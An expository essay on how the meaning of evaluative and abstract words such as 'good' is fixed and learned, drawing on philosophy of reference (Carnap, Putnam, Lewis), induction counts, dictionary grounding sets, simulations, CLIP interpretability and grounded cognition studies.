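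Carnap's own version used descriptions that each mark every simple sentence of a language as true or false. Quine objected that this works only if the simple sentences are independent of one another. Otherwise, one of the descriptions makes both "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" true. To rule out that description, one must already know what "bachelor" means.

Intensions explain some disagreements about what is good. Two doctors may disagree about whether giving a patient a drug would be good because one believes the drug works and the other doesn't. They can have the same intension for "good" and differ only about which situation they are in. This can't explain Ana and Ben's disagreement if they agree on every fact about farms and animals, because they then have the same situation in mind and judge it differently. Either their intensions differ, or at least one of them is mistaken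 about what their own word applies to.

Two words can also apply to the same things in every possible situation and still differ in meaning. For example, "triangular" means having three angles and "trilateral" means having three sides. Any flat, closed, straight-sided figure with one property must have the other, so the words have the same intension. But a child might count a figure's corners without thinking about its sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), David Lewis, who did much to develop the theory of possible worlds, suggested in 1986 that a structured account could distinguish the two properties. One would be built from "three" and "angle", and the other from "three" and "side". This approach would be less useful for "good", which has no obvious parts.

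Moral language seems to need distinctions between descriptions that apply in exactly the same cases. It may be true that you ought to call your sister, but it sounds wrong to say that you ought to call your sister and be identical to yourself, even though you can't call her without being identical to yourself.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson distrusts these judgments. People accept that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but they hesitate to say that she is a female fox because she is a vixen. The two sentences differ only in where the synonyms appear, so people seem to see a difference where there is none. He concludes that such judgments are poor evidence for distinctions finer than intensions, and that theories built to match them are built on errors. Critics reply, among other things, that psychological experiments contradict parts of his account of how people make these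 judgments.

In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with Williamson, Kit Fine separates a question about reality from a question about language. Someone could hold that being triangular and being trilateral are the same property, but that the two words differ in meaning. Similarly, someone might think that in every possible situation the good acts are exactly those that produce the most happiness, and even that this is all goodness is, without thinking that "good" means "producing the most happiness".

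### Sixteen rules that fit twelve examples

Real learners never see a complete reference set, let alone one for every possible situation. We can count how many possible meanings a partial set leaves open.

Suppose a learner describes acts by four yes/no features: whether the act helps someone, whether it is honest, whether it costs the doer anything and whether it happens in public. With *n* such features there are 2ⁿ kinds of act, so here there are 2⁴ = 16. A rule for "good" sorts every kind into good or bad. That makes two options for each of 16 kinds, or 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Every time a teacher labels a new kind, half of the remaining rules drop out. After *k* kinds, the number of rules that still fit every label is

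2^(2ⁿ − *k*)

With 12 of the 16 kinds labelled, 2⁴ = 16 rules remain.

Say the teacher has labelled all eight kinds of unhelpful act bad and all four kinds of helpful, honest act good. The learner has seen no helpful lies. Here are four of the sixteen rules that fit the labels perfectly, with their verdicts on the missing cases:

| An act is good if it | Costly public lie | Costly private lie | Costless public lie | Costless private lie |
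|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps someone | good | good | good | good |
| helps someone and is honest | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| helps someone and is either honest or costly | good | good | bad | bad |
| helps someone and is either honest or public | good | bad | good | bad |

Each kind of helpful lie is good under eight of the sixteen rules and bad under the other eight. A learner who gives all the rules equal weight has learned nothing about helpful lies, even after seeing three quarters of the kinds of act. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes this count to any number of labels. If the teacher also used "neutral", the learner would start with 3¹⁶ rules, or about 43 million, and still have 3⁴ = 81 after twelve labeled examples.

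Four features are far too few to describe real acts, and the number of possible rules grows quickly as features are added. Seven features allow about 3 × 10³⁸ rules. Twenty features give 1,048,576 kinds of act, and if a teacher labeled a million of them, 2^48,576 rules would still fit the labels.

So a learner needs some reason besides fit with the labels to prefer one rule to another. Computer scientists call this a bias, which they use as a neutral term. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. No bias is best for every purpose. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes David Wolpert's theorem that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, on average across all possible ways of labelling them.

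That average includes an enormous number of labellings with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. The same paper argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies the case of seven features and finds that networks favour simple rules. They beat chance on unseen examples when the rule behind the labels is simple.

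A preference for simplicity might not help with "good". The simplest rule in the table is that an act is good if it helps someone. If the teacher had the second rule in mind, a learner with this preference would get all twelve labelled kinds right and every helpful lie wrong. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption, and that the choice of language is part of that assumption. If a language had the word "plon" for acts that help someone and are honest or public, the last rule in the table would be as short as a rule can be. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" works similarly. Something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed after it. Every emerald seen before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

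Anyone who teaches an evaluative word from labelled cases, to a child or to a neural network, therefore relies on the learner's bias for the kinds of case the labels don't cover. Testing the learner on more cases of the familiar kinds won't reveal a mismatch, because all sixteen rules give the right answers for those. Adding more labels of the same kinds won't help much either. Labelling one helpful lie would separate the first two rules, but the teacher has to think of the rival rules first, and it may never occur to her that the learner is paying attention to whether an act happens in public. She can also say that lies are bad even when they help, which settles all four missing kinds at once if the learner understands the sentence.

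### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam similarly argued that knowing every true sentence of a language would not settle what its words refer to. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates the reasoning with three words and five objects, but three objects are enough.

Imagine a world that contains only a cat called Nana, a dog called Rex and a cherry called Ruby. The dog chases the cat. Now swap every object for another, the cat for the dog, the dog for the cherry and the cherry for the cat, and reinterpret every word to match:

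| Expression | Usual interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the dog |
| "is an animal" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the cherry |
| "chases" | dog to cat | cherry to dog |

"Nana is a cat" is true on the usual interpretation because the cat is in the set for "is a cat". On the reshuffled interpretation, it is true because the dog is in the new set. "Ruby is an animal" is false on both, and "Rex chases Nana" and "every cat is an animal" are true on both. Every other sentence built from these words and ordinary logical terms such as "not" and "every" also keeps its truth value. If π is the swap, this is because an object *x* belongs to a set *S* exactly when π(*x*) belongs to π(*S*).

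Carnap's intensions don't block the argument, because one can reshuffle the objects in each possible situation separately. Putnam constructed an interpretation that keeps "a cat is on a mat" true in exactly the same situations, even though "cat" refers to cherries in situations like ours, where some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees.

Putnam argued that appealing to causes does not fix the meaning of "cat". People learned the word from cats, and seeing a cat causes them to say it, but he answered that this explanation is just more theory. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is another sentence, and one can reinterpret "cause" along with the other words so that the sentence is true of cherries. He used the argument against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory that fits every observation could be false. If some interpretation always makes such a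 theory true, and nothing rules that interpretation out, it is hard to see how the theory could be false.

### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds the conclusion incredible and thinks the mistake lies in the reply that any proposed constraint on reference is just more theory to be interpreted. Someone who proposes that causes constrain reference means that the right interpretation has to fit the actual causes, not just make the sentence about causes true. A sceptic can keep asking what the word "cause" refers to and never lose the debate, but Lewis remarks that winning it wouldn't make the sceptic right.

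Lewis's own constraint concerns what words refer to. Most sets are arbitrary jumbles, but a few have members that really are alike, and Lewis holds that these few are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are a better candidate than metal things, which are better than green things, which are better than grue things, and even grue things are far better than a random assortment. On his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's beliefs true and giving their words eligible referents.

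In the example, the reshuffled interpretation makes "is an animal" refer to a dog and a cherry, which are less alike than a dog and a cat. Eligibility alone does little to rule out a swap of only the cat and the dog, because "animal" would keep its usual set. But Lewis also thinks that our beliefs about reference include causal ones, such as the belief that cats are the source of our word "cat". As long as "source" refers to a natural relation rather than a reshuffled one, swapping cats with dogs makes that belief false.

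Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and medieval-sounding. Lewis asked what was wrong with sounding medieval. He thought physicists already look for the properties that make things objectively alike, and he gave mass and charge as examples of the most natural ones. Other properties are more natural the fewer steps it takes to define them from these. Defining cats or puddles takes many steps, but defining a random assortment of things takes far more.

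Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, also applies the idea to thought. He considers Saul Kripke's example of "quadding", which matches adding for small numbers but always gives 5 for large ones. Someone who has only ever worked with small numbers has done nothing that fits adding better than quadding. Lewis says she still intends to add, because quadding is less natural. It is "worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition needs an extra "or". For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes it correct to interpret someone as thinking of one property rather than another. Naturalness differs from a learner's bias, which is a fact about a brain or a program, since Lewis denies that properties become natural because people take an interest in them.

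Goodness looks like a weak candidate by these standards. If good things share only membership in a long either/or list, then defining goodness takes a great many disjunctions, which lowers its rank, and the chain of definitions from mass and charge to goodness would be very long if it exists at all. A low rank doesn't disqualify goodness, since "grue" refers to grue things despite their low rank, because Goodman's definition leaves no better candidate. But people's use of "good" gives much less guidance than Goodman's definition does, since Ana and Ben apply the word differently, and Lewis needs naturalness to settle such cases.

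Some philosophers hold that moral properties are highly natural in their own right, even if they are hard to define in physical terms. This would explain how Ana and Ben can refer to the same property while disagreeing about what has it. But the view needs a separate argument, because physics does not support it.

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams gives an explanation that doesn't start from Lewis's ranking. He connects the concept of moral wrongness with blame, since people who judge an act wrong blame whoever did it unless there is an excuse. On his account, the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which her beliefs and actions respond best to the reasons there are. A concept that leads people to blame one another would then refer to whatever there is good reason to blame people for, even if they are mistaken about what that is. A similar account might work for "good",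 with approval or choice in place of blame. That account would require facts about what there is reason to approve of, and anyone who doubts that goodness is a natural property may well doubt those facts too.

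## Learning abstract concepts through definitions and other words

Harnad thinks that we learn some categories through direct grounding and most of the others from what people tell us, and he uses this second route to explain how we learn abstract concepts. When a teacher says that lies are bad even when they help, for instance, she settles in one sentence what twelve labelled examples left open.

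*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-wrote, explains the German word "Schadenfreude" as glee at another's misfortune. An English speaker who hears this explanation can use the word at once. She may have learned "glee" when someone pointed out people who looked and acted gleeful and had reason to, and others who didn't. She could have learned "misfortune" that way too, but more likely learned it from an earlier description. That description also used words she had to know already, so the chain of descriptions must eventually reach words she learned in another way.

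Harnad applies this to goodness, truth and beauty. Parents, jurists and theologians tell us which acts are good and why, though we also experience some of the consequences ourselves. He thinks we may rely more on our own senses and less on critics to learn what is beautiful. We meet many true and false statements in daily life, as when a child hears that there are biscuits in the tin and looks inside. He compares the formal theory of truth to the theory of prime numbers, which can be explained in words, though the learner will probably have to try dividing a few numbers and must have counted things first-hand long before. Harnad doesn't work out a full chain of descriptions for any of the three concepts.

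### Learning by toil and by theft

In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (2001), Cangelosi and Harnad used a simulated world to compare direct learning, which they called "sensorimotor toil", with learning from others, which they called "symbolic theft" even though it takes nothing away from those others.

The simulated foragers moved around a grid of 400 cells containing 40 mushrooms. They had to eat any mushroom with black spots and mark the location of any mushroom with a dark stalk. If a mushroom had both features, more of the same kind would soon grow there, so they had to eat it, mark the place and come back later. The mushrooms also varied in three irrelevant features.

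Each forager was a small neural network in a population of 100. At the end of each generation, the 20 most successful had five offspring each. The offspring inherited their parents' initial connections, with random changes, but nothing their parents had learned. For 200 generations, the foragers learned only to eat and to mark, by trial and correction, and to make a distinct call for each. Then they had to learn when to return. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features. Thieves got only another forager's calls, not the features, so they had to learn that "eat" and "mark" together meant a mushroom worth returning to.

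Over ten runs, the best thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. In a second experiment, Cangelosi and Harnad started with a population of 50 thieves and 50 toilers. The thieves completely replaced the toilers in fewer than ten generations.

This is largely because the thieves had an easier task. A toiler had to discover which two of five features mattered, whereas a thief received only the two relevant facts. The thieves still got correction after each attempt, but a person who understands the sentence "return to any mushroom that you would both eat and mark" doesn't need any attempts.

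The networks represented mushrooms as points in a five-dimensional space, and theft also changed the distances between categories. The average distance between mushrooms worth returning to and those that were only edible was 1.25 in thieves and 1.10 in toilers. The distance between the only edible mushrooms and those to be left alone was slightly smaller in thieves, at 0.93 compared with 1.02 in toilers. The comparison is uneven, though, because the thieves' networks were responding to calls, which were the same for every mushroom of a kind, while the toilers' networks were responding to the mushrooms' features.

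The category the thieves learned had a simple sensory rule, black spots and a dark stalk. The toilers could find this rule themselves, so theft was only a shortcut. According to the vanishing intersections argument, "good" has no such rule, and it isn't obvious that description helps without one. Suppose a definition combines sensory words using only "and", "or" and "not". Anyone who can detect what each sensory word stands for can detect what the defined word stands for, by checking the parts and combining the answers. The defined word therefore has a sensory rule, though it may be long and full of alternatives. So if no sensory rule sorts good things correctly, no definition of this kind can either, and neither can a chain of such definitions.

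Harnad could also reply that descriptions can include more than sights and sounds, such as what happened earlier, what somebody wanted or what would have happened otherwise. For example, an adult can tell a child that handing over a toy is generous only if nobody forced you to. The child knows what being forced feels like, even though an onlooker might see no difference between a forced gift and a willing one. This reply makes indirect grounding more plausible for "good", but the chain of descriptions then ends partly in feelings and social experience, not only in what the five senses detect.

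### A dictionary as a network

Dictionaries offer a way to study chains of descriptions exactly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* treats each word as a point, or vertex, and draws an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Suppose a reader knows a set of words *U* and can learn a new word only if she knows every word in its definition. After one round of looking up words, she knows

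*R*(*U*) = *U* plus every word whose defining words all belong to *U*

She then repeats the process with her larger vocabulary until a round adds no new words. If she has learned the whole dictionary by then, *U* is a grounding set.

Here is a dictionary of seven words. To keep it small, assume that the reader already knows "giving", "others", "not" and "or".

| Word | Definition | Defining words that count |
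|---|---|---|
| good | giving pleasure | pleasure |
| bad | not good | good |
| pleasure | a good feeling | good, feeling |
| pain | a bad feeling | bad, feeling |
| feeling | a pleasure or a pain | pleasure, pain |
| kind | giving others pleasure | pleasure |
| cruel | giving others pain | pain |

A reader who starts with "pleasure" and "pain" learns "good", "feeling", "kind" and "cruel" in the first round and "bad" in the second, so "pleasure" and "pain" are a grounding set. If she starts with "pleasure" alone, she learns "good", "kind" and "bad" but can't learn the rest, because she needs "feeling" to learn "pain" and "pain" to learn "feeling".

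Circles like this one are the only obstacle. If a reader knows none of the words in a circle, she can't learn any of them first, because the definition of each contains another. If she knows at least one word in every circle, the words she doesn't know form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition made up entirely of words she knows. Once she has learned it, the same is true of the words that remain, so she can eventually learn every word in the dictionary. A grounding set is therefore any set that includes at least one word from every circle, which mathematicians call a feedback vertex set.

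In the example, "good" and "pleasure" form a circle, and so do "pleasure" and "feeling", and "pain" and "feeling". No single word is in all three circles, so the reader must already know at least two words. These could be "pleasure" and "pain", "pleasure" and "feeling", or "good" and "feeling". With either of the first two pairs, she can learn "good" from its definition, but with the third, she has to know it beforehand. Nothing in the network favors one pair over another.

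Different definitions would give a different answer. In the 2008 paper's own fifteen-word example, "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good", so a reader has to learn one of the two without the dictionary. The method also assumes that every definition is correct, but many people would deny that whatever gives pleasure is good, and the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that "good" can't be defined at all.

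### The smallest grounding sets of real dictionaries

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues applied this method to four English dictionaries. They first removed every word that appears in no definition, such as "kind" and "cruel" in the example, and repeated this until no such words were left. The remainder, which they called the kernel, is always a grounding set but usually not the smallest one. Finding the smallest is much harder, and no known method does it quickly for every network. The researchers found exact solutions for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computing produced sets close to the smallest.

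| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Someone who knew the right 373 words could therefore, in principle, learn the other 24,759 words in the Cambridge dictionary from definitions alone. A great many sets of this size would work, just as any of three pairs would in the small example.

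The researchers then checked how concrete the words are, using the Brysbaert ratings, and at what age people learn them. Most of each kernel is a large, tightly connected Core, in which definitions lead from any word to nearly any other. Small clusters called Satellites surround it. On average, people learn Core words earliest and use them most often, followed by Satellite words and then the rest of the dictionary.

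The Satellites are more concrete than the Core, which is only about as concrete as the words outside the kernel, though we might expect the Core to be the most concrete part of the dictionary if people built their vocabulary on concrete words. Between 51% and 84% of each smallest grounding set comes from the Core. So although few words need direct grounding, many of them may be impossible to teach by pointing. The differences in concreteness are modest, however, and they shrink when the researchers account for how common the words are. Many of the rarer words also have no ratings.

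Reaching a word in the network is also easier than understanding it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar, so they treated "an animal that eats plants" and "a plant that eats animals" as the same definition. A reader with only this information couldn't tell whether "herbivore" applied to a cow or a Venus flytrap.

The researchers think people probably combine experience and description throughout their lives. They consider it "almost certainly false" that people ground a few hundred words and then learn everything else from definitions.

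Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to better handle words with several meanings. They used a program to translate the definitions in eight dictionaries into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a network of concepts and labelled relations. The notation has separate concepts for "admonish" meaning to warn and "admonish" meaning to scold. They then compared the results with ordinary word networks.

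In seven of the eight, the kernel was larger in the new networks. In a children's dictionary, for example, it grew from 2,813 words to 3,252 concepts, even though the new network was smaller overall. More of the vocabulary may therefore depend on circular definitions than it appears from the word networks. As the researchers simplified the new networks further, the remaining concepts tended to be more abstract and learned at a younger age, which agrees with the earlier finding about the Core. This trend was not clear in the ordinary word networks.

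Goulet and colleagues have not yet extracted the smallest grounding sets from the new networks. Their method also discards most definitions, keeping 59,411 of the 301,240 in Merriam-Webster, partly because it still allows only one definition per concept. After simplification, 61 words remained in all eight ordinary networks, including "food", "hand" and "water" but also "law", "mind" and "power". "Good" is not among the 61, but its absence is weak evidence about whether the word needs direct grounding, because the procedure also removes words it has already assigned to the grounding set.

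### Pictures borrowed from concrete words

Dictionary networks show which words a reader could learn from definitions, but not whether a description conveys anything of what its words feel or look like. Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, cites an experiment in which descriptions apparently did this. Günther and colleagues taught people new concepts using only text that connected each concept with things that are high up or low down. Afterwards, people responded faster to sentences about a concept if they had to move their hand in the matching direction, even though they had never perceived an instance of the concept.

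Utsumi tested the idea on existing words with a computer model. He gave each word a text vector, based on the words that appear near it in a collection of 560 million words. He also gave it a picture vector, by running 20 Flickr images for the word through an image-recognition network and averaging the results. For abstract words, he then tried replacing this picture vector with the average of the picture vectors of up to ten concrete words with similar text vectors. For "love", these words might include "kiss", "mother" and "wedding".

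To compare the two kinds of picture vector, Utsumi used an existing dataset in which people had rated 533 words on 65 attributes, such as how strongly they connect each word with colour, pain, other people or pleasant feelings. He trained a small neural network to predict these ratings from a word's vectors. He tested it on groups of related words left out of the training, so that it couldn't do well just by copying the ratings of near-synonyms. The scores below are average correlations between predicted and actual ratings, for two ways of deciding which words count as abstract.

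| Information about the abstract word | 116 words with concreteness below 3 | 214 words with concreteness below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| text and borrowed pictures | 0.772 | 0.731 |
| text and its own pictures | 0.764 | 0.724 |
| text only | 0.755 | 0.716 |
| borrowed pictures only | 0.626 | 0.529 |
| its own pictures only | 0.536 | 0.480 |

Pictures borrowed from a word's neighbours did better than the word's own pictures in every comparison. The difference was large when the network had no text vectors, but that comparison favours the borrowed pictures in two ways. Utsumi used text to choose the neighbours, so a borrowed picture vector already reflects information from text. It can also average 200 images instead of 20, which should remove much of what is accidental about any one image.

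Text alone predicts most of what this method can predict about how people rate abstract words. Adding borrowed pictures to the network's text vectors raises the score by only 0.017 in the first group and 0.015 in the second, though both gains are statistically significant. In the larger group, the model with borrowed pictures did not do significantly better than one that used pictures for concrete words and only text for abstract ones.

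The benefit also depends on the word. Pictures borrowed from words such as "sunset", "dusk" and "candlelight" helped with "evening". Borrowed pictures made no clear difference for "angry" or "truth", and they made the predictions for "fix" worse. They generally helped little with emotion words. Utsumi suggests that people ground these words directly in what they feel, or that text already carries the emotional information. He adds that a highly abstract word like "truth" may have no closely related concrete words that could supply pictures.

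### How image models get from fire to anger

Some image models appear to recognise abstract concepts through concrete things, though nobody designed them to. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) takes its name from metonymy, the use of one thing to stand for a related thing, as when "the crown" stands for the monarchy. It hypothesises that a model recognises an icon for "angry" through concrete things in the picture, such as fire and an upset face.

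The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture. This criterion excluded "truth", which is hard to picture and so has no standard image. We can therefore learn from the study how a model might handle "angry" or "chemistry", but not how it might handle the words that are hardest to ground in the senses.

The researchers mainly studied a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For the tracing experiments, they selected 100 words and ten icons per word in each of three groups, which were defined by how much of the icon was writing. CLIP's first choice was the correct word for 74.3% of the icons.

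To see how CLIP reached its answer, the researchers approximated the calculations in each layer with a large set of features, only a small fraction of which are active at any one time. They labelled each feature by what tended to be in the picture when it was active, such as a colour, shape or object. Then they worked backwards from the answer to estimate how much each feature had contributed to it. Colours and simple shapes contributed most in every layer, but the share from objects grew in the later ones. For icons consisting mainly of writing, many paths went from shapes to letters instead, which suggests that CLIP was recognising the written word.

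A feature's calculated contribution to an answer may not match its actual effect, so the researchers also added random noise to the features on the most influential paths. They measured the change in −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct word. Adding fairly strong noise to the features responsible for half of the total contribution raised −log *p* by more than 2, which means that *p* fell to roughly a seventh of its original value (*e*² ≈ 7.4). Equally strong noise in randomly chosen features had a tiny effect by comparison.

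In a complementary experiment, the researchers kept only the features they had traced, plus the most active 3–4% of the others. This nearly restored the model's original output. The same number of randomly chosen features didn't, even when the researchers put all the other features back.

These experiments show that the traced paths matter. They are weaker evidence about the role of fire, because the noise also affected the colours and shapes on the same paths. Testing fire's role would require removing the fire feature alone, leaving red and orange intact, and seeing whether "angry" became less likely.

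Icons are also an unusually favourable case. A designer draws flames next to a face because viewers already connect fire with anger. Recognising the icon therefore depends partly on knowing a convention, and is a different task from recognising that a quiet colleague is angry.

### Whether a related picture is part of the meaning

Fire is not part of what "angry" means. People get angry without any fire nearby, and a campfire isn't angry. Similarly, courtrooms are not part of what "justice" means, since judges give unjust verdicts there too. Associating "justice" with courtrooms may help a learner remember the word, but it doesn't help her tell a just verdict from an unjust one. Choosing pictures by text similarity may even make this harder. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so "justice" and "injustice" could easily end up with many of the same pictures.

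Harnad raises a related objection to theories that explain concept learning as association. To associate the word "dog" with dogs, a learner first has to recognise that various animals are things of the same kind, which is the ability these theories were supposed to explain. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues add that a network of associations only connects words with other words. They admit that the same is true of a dictionary, but they think a reader can learn from a definition what the word refers to. "Round red fruit" helps a shopper find the apples, while "pie" and "worm" don't, though they may come to mind just as quickly. The objection is therefore more damaging to borrowed pictures than to definitions.

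Utsumi's scores are a partial reply, since borrowed pictures improve predictions of how people rate abstract words. But many of the ratings measure how strongly people connect a word with colours, sounds, places or feelings, and a picture merely associated with the word could predict such ratings quite well.

*Metonymic Circuits* tests the objection more directly. Three people examined 300 of the links the researchers had traced between concrete things and abstract words, along with 75 mismatched pairs. Where at least two of them agreed, they judged that the thing had a recognisable relation to the particular word it was paired with, such as cause and effect or part and whole, in 74.6% of the real links and 22.9% of the mismatched pairs. They classified 45.6% of the real links as metonymy in the strict sense.

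The researchers also checked whether the most influential concrete things were simply those named most often alongside the abstract word in CLIP's training captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07, so the model doesn't seem to be repeating word associations from the captions. It could still have learned associations between the images themselves.

Both results suggest that the links are more than accidents of the training captions. Still, a link can be systematic without being part of a word's meaning, in the way that smoke is a reliable sign of fire but not part of what "fire" means.

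A more modest defence is that a related picture gives the learner somewhere to start. A child who hears "unfair" while somebody is cutting a cake has a scene to attach the word to, and explanations and corrections can later teach the child that it applies to more than cakes. On this view, learners distinguish fair from unfair mostly through other people's words, so the picture doesn't need to contain the meaning. An experiment could test this by giving some learners such a scene with a description, giving others only the description, and asking both groups to judge new cases that look alike but differ in fairness.

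## Learning abstract concepts through situations, feelings and other people

A child who hears "unfair" while somebody is cutting a cake takes in more than the size of the slices. She wanted the bigger one, she is upset, and her older brother is telling everyone what is wrong with the cut. The vanishing intersections argument covers only what such scenes look and sound like. Several theories in psychology hold that people learn abstract concepts from the other parts of experience, such as their desires, their feelings and what other people say. These theories belong to a wider research programme called grounded or embodied cognition, whose central claim is that thinking about something partly reuses the brain systems for perceiving, moving and feeling.

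### Re-enacting whole situations

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking of something partly re-enacts earlier experiences of it, a process he calls simulation. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, give the example of a cup on a table. Hearing about the cup revives stored fragments of perception, such as the shape of a table and the colour of a cup, which combine to form the thought. For an abstract concept, the simulation includes a whole situation, along with sensations inside the body and awareness of one's own thinking. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, give the example of justice, which might bring back a court hearing with two opposing parties, the triumph of the winners and the shock of the losers. Barsalou analyses truth in the same way, as the experience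 of finding that a thought matches what one sees.

If states of mind count as features, instances of a concept that look nothing alike may still share something. A smaller slice of cake and a referee's bad decision can both make a person angry. But people also get angry about bad luck, so the shared feature has to be anger at getting less than one deserves, and a child who can feel that already has most of the concept of unfairness. Barsalou could reply that the rest of the situation helps, and that being angry while somebody else enjoys the bigger slice may be enough for a rough first version of the concept, which other people can then correct.

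Much of the evidence comes from property generation, in which people list what comes to mind for a word. In 2005, Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings asked people to do this for three highly abstract words ("truth", "freedom" and "invention"), three concrete ones such as "sofa", and three in between, such as "farming". *The representation of abstract words* (Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues, 2011) reports that the lists for the abstract words focused on mental states, along with social content and events, and dealt less with physical settings.

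Nine words are very few, and Harpaintner and colleagues did the same with 296 abstract German nouns. Sixty people took part. Ten of them responded to each noun, and they listed 3.37 properties per noun on average. Two coders then classified the answers:

| Kind of answer | An example for "sympathy" | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| something people sense or do with their bodies | hug | 33.7% |
| an inner state, emotion or evaluation | joy | 32.5% |
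| a verbal association or another abstract concept | sun | 26.0% |
| a social situation | friends | 7.8% |

These figures fit poorly with Allan Paivio's older dual coding theory, which holds that the mind represents concrete words both verbally and pictorially but abstract words only verbally. Only about a quarter of the answers were purely verbal. However, the instructions may have encouraged sensory answers, since they called for situations as well as properties and gave "colourful", "loud" and "hearing voices" as sample answers for "hallucination".

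The lists also don't reveal a sensory feature that all the instances share. The coders counted "colourful painting" as a visual property of creativity, but a creative proof has no colours. People evidently think of particular examples they can picture, as Barsalou's theory predicts, but someone who had learned "creativity" from a definition might think of a painting too. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* cautions against treating property lists as a direct record of what is in the mind, because some parts of a concept are hard to put into words.

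Utsumi has two objections to Barsalou's theory. The first is a thought experiment about explaining love with pictures alone. Pictures of a kiss or a wedding would convey some of the concept and a whole film would convey more, but part would still be missing, and justice or democracy would be even harder to convey. Barsalou can answer that pictures leave out the inner half of the situation, such as what the person feels. The second objection is harder to meet. A child often hears "dog" with a dog in view, but people seldom say "democracy" while casting a vote, so it is unclear how the word becomes connected with the right situations. A later version of the theory gives language a larger role, with word associations coming first and simulation following when a task demands deeper understanding. But this version describes how adults use words they already know, so it doesn't answer Utsumi's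 question about how those words are learned.

Brain scans provide some further support for Barsalou's theory. According to *The role of language in emotion*, thinking about "convince" activates regions that people use to think about other minds, while thinking about "arithmetic" activates regions for dealing with numbers. But almost any theory would predict that people who think about convincing someone will think about that person's mind.

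### Emotion and the sense of one's own body

Kousta and colleagues give emotion a special role. They think every concept combines information from the senses, movement, emotion and language. In their view, the senses and movement contribute most to concrete concepts, while emotion and language contribute most to abstract ones. Lenci and colleagues (2018) call this the affective grounding hypothesis.

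In the main experiments, people saw a string of letters and decided as quickly as they could whether it was a word. People are usually faster with concrete words. Kousta and colleagues chose 40 abstract and 40 concrete words that were equal, on average, in length, frequency, familiarity and several other respects, including how easily they bring an image to mind. The 58 participants recognised these abstract words faster on average, in 568 milliseconds compared with 590 for the concrete words.

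The researchers suspected that the abstract words had an advantage because more of them were emotionally charged. In a second experiment, they used 774 words that people rate as close to neutral, and the abstract ones had no advantage. In a third, they used words ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant. The abstract words again had an advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers included emotion in the analysis.

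These results concern recognising words, which takes much less than understanding them, and other laboratories have found different patterns. *The effect of emotional valence on concrete and abstract words* (2026) cites a study of German nouns by Kanske and Kotz in which emotion affected only the concrete ones.

Kousta and colleagues also suggest that feelings could help children start learning abstract words. Children have emotions before they can talk. When a child learns "happy", she discovers that a word can stand for something inside a person that nobody can point at, which may prepare her for other abstract words. The researchers cite a 1985 finding that 76.7% of children aged 18 to 23 months had learned the meanings of "good" and "happy". A toddler may use "good" only for praise and nice food, so the finding doesn't measure how much of the adult concept she has.

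If the suggestion is right, children should learn emotionally charged abstract words before neutral ones. Adults' estimates of when they learned words fit this prediction for both pleasant and unpleasant words, but in Kousta and colleagues' analysis valence explained just under 8% of the variation in those estimates among abstract words. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, a review, describes a later analysis of more than 13,000 words with a similar result. It also describes a test of how accurately children aged 6 to 12 recognised abstract words. Emotional charge affected their accuracy only at ages 8 and 9. The theory predicts that emotion matters most for the youngest children, but they knew too few of the words for a fair test.

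A more basic problem is that a feeling doesn't identify a concept. *From Affordances to Abstract Words* describes rating studies in which emotionally charged words such as "trust" and "chocolate" tended to cluster together, however abstract they were. Someone who knew only that both words are pleasant couldn't tell trust from chocolate. Kousta and colleagues can reply that they never meant emotion to be the whole meaning, but then people must distinguish concepts mostly through language or the rest of the situation. "Good" may be an exception, since being pleasant covers much of what a small child means by it, but even she will soon be told that some things that feel good, such as taking her brother's biscuit, are not good.

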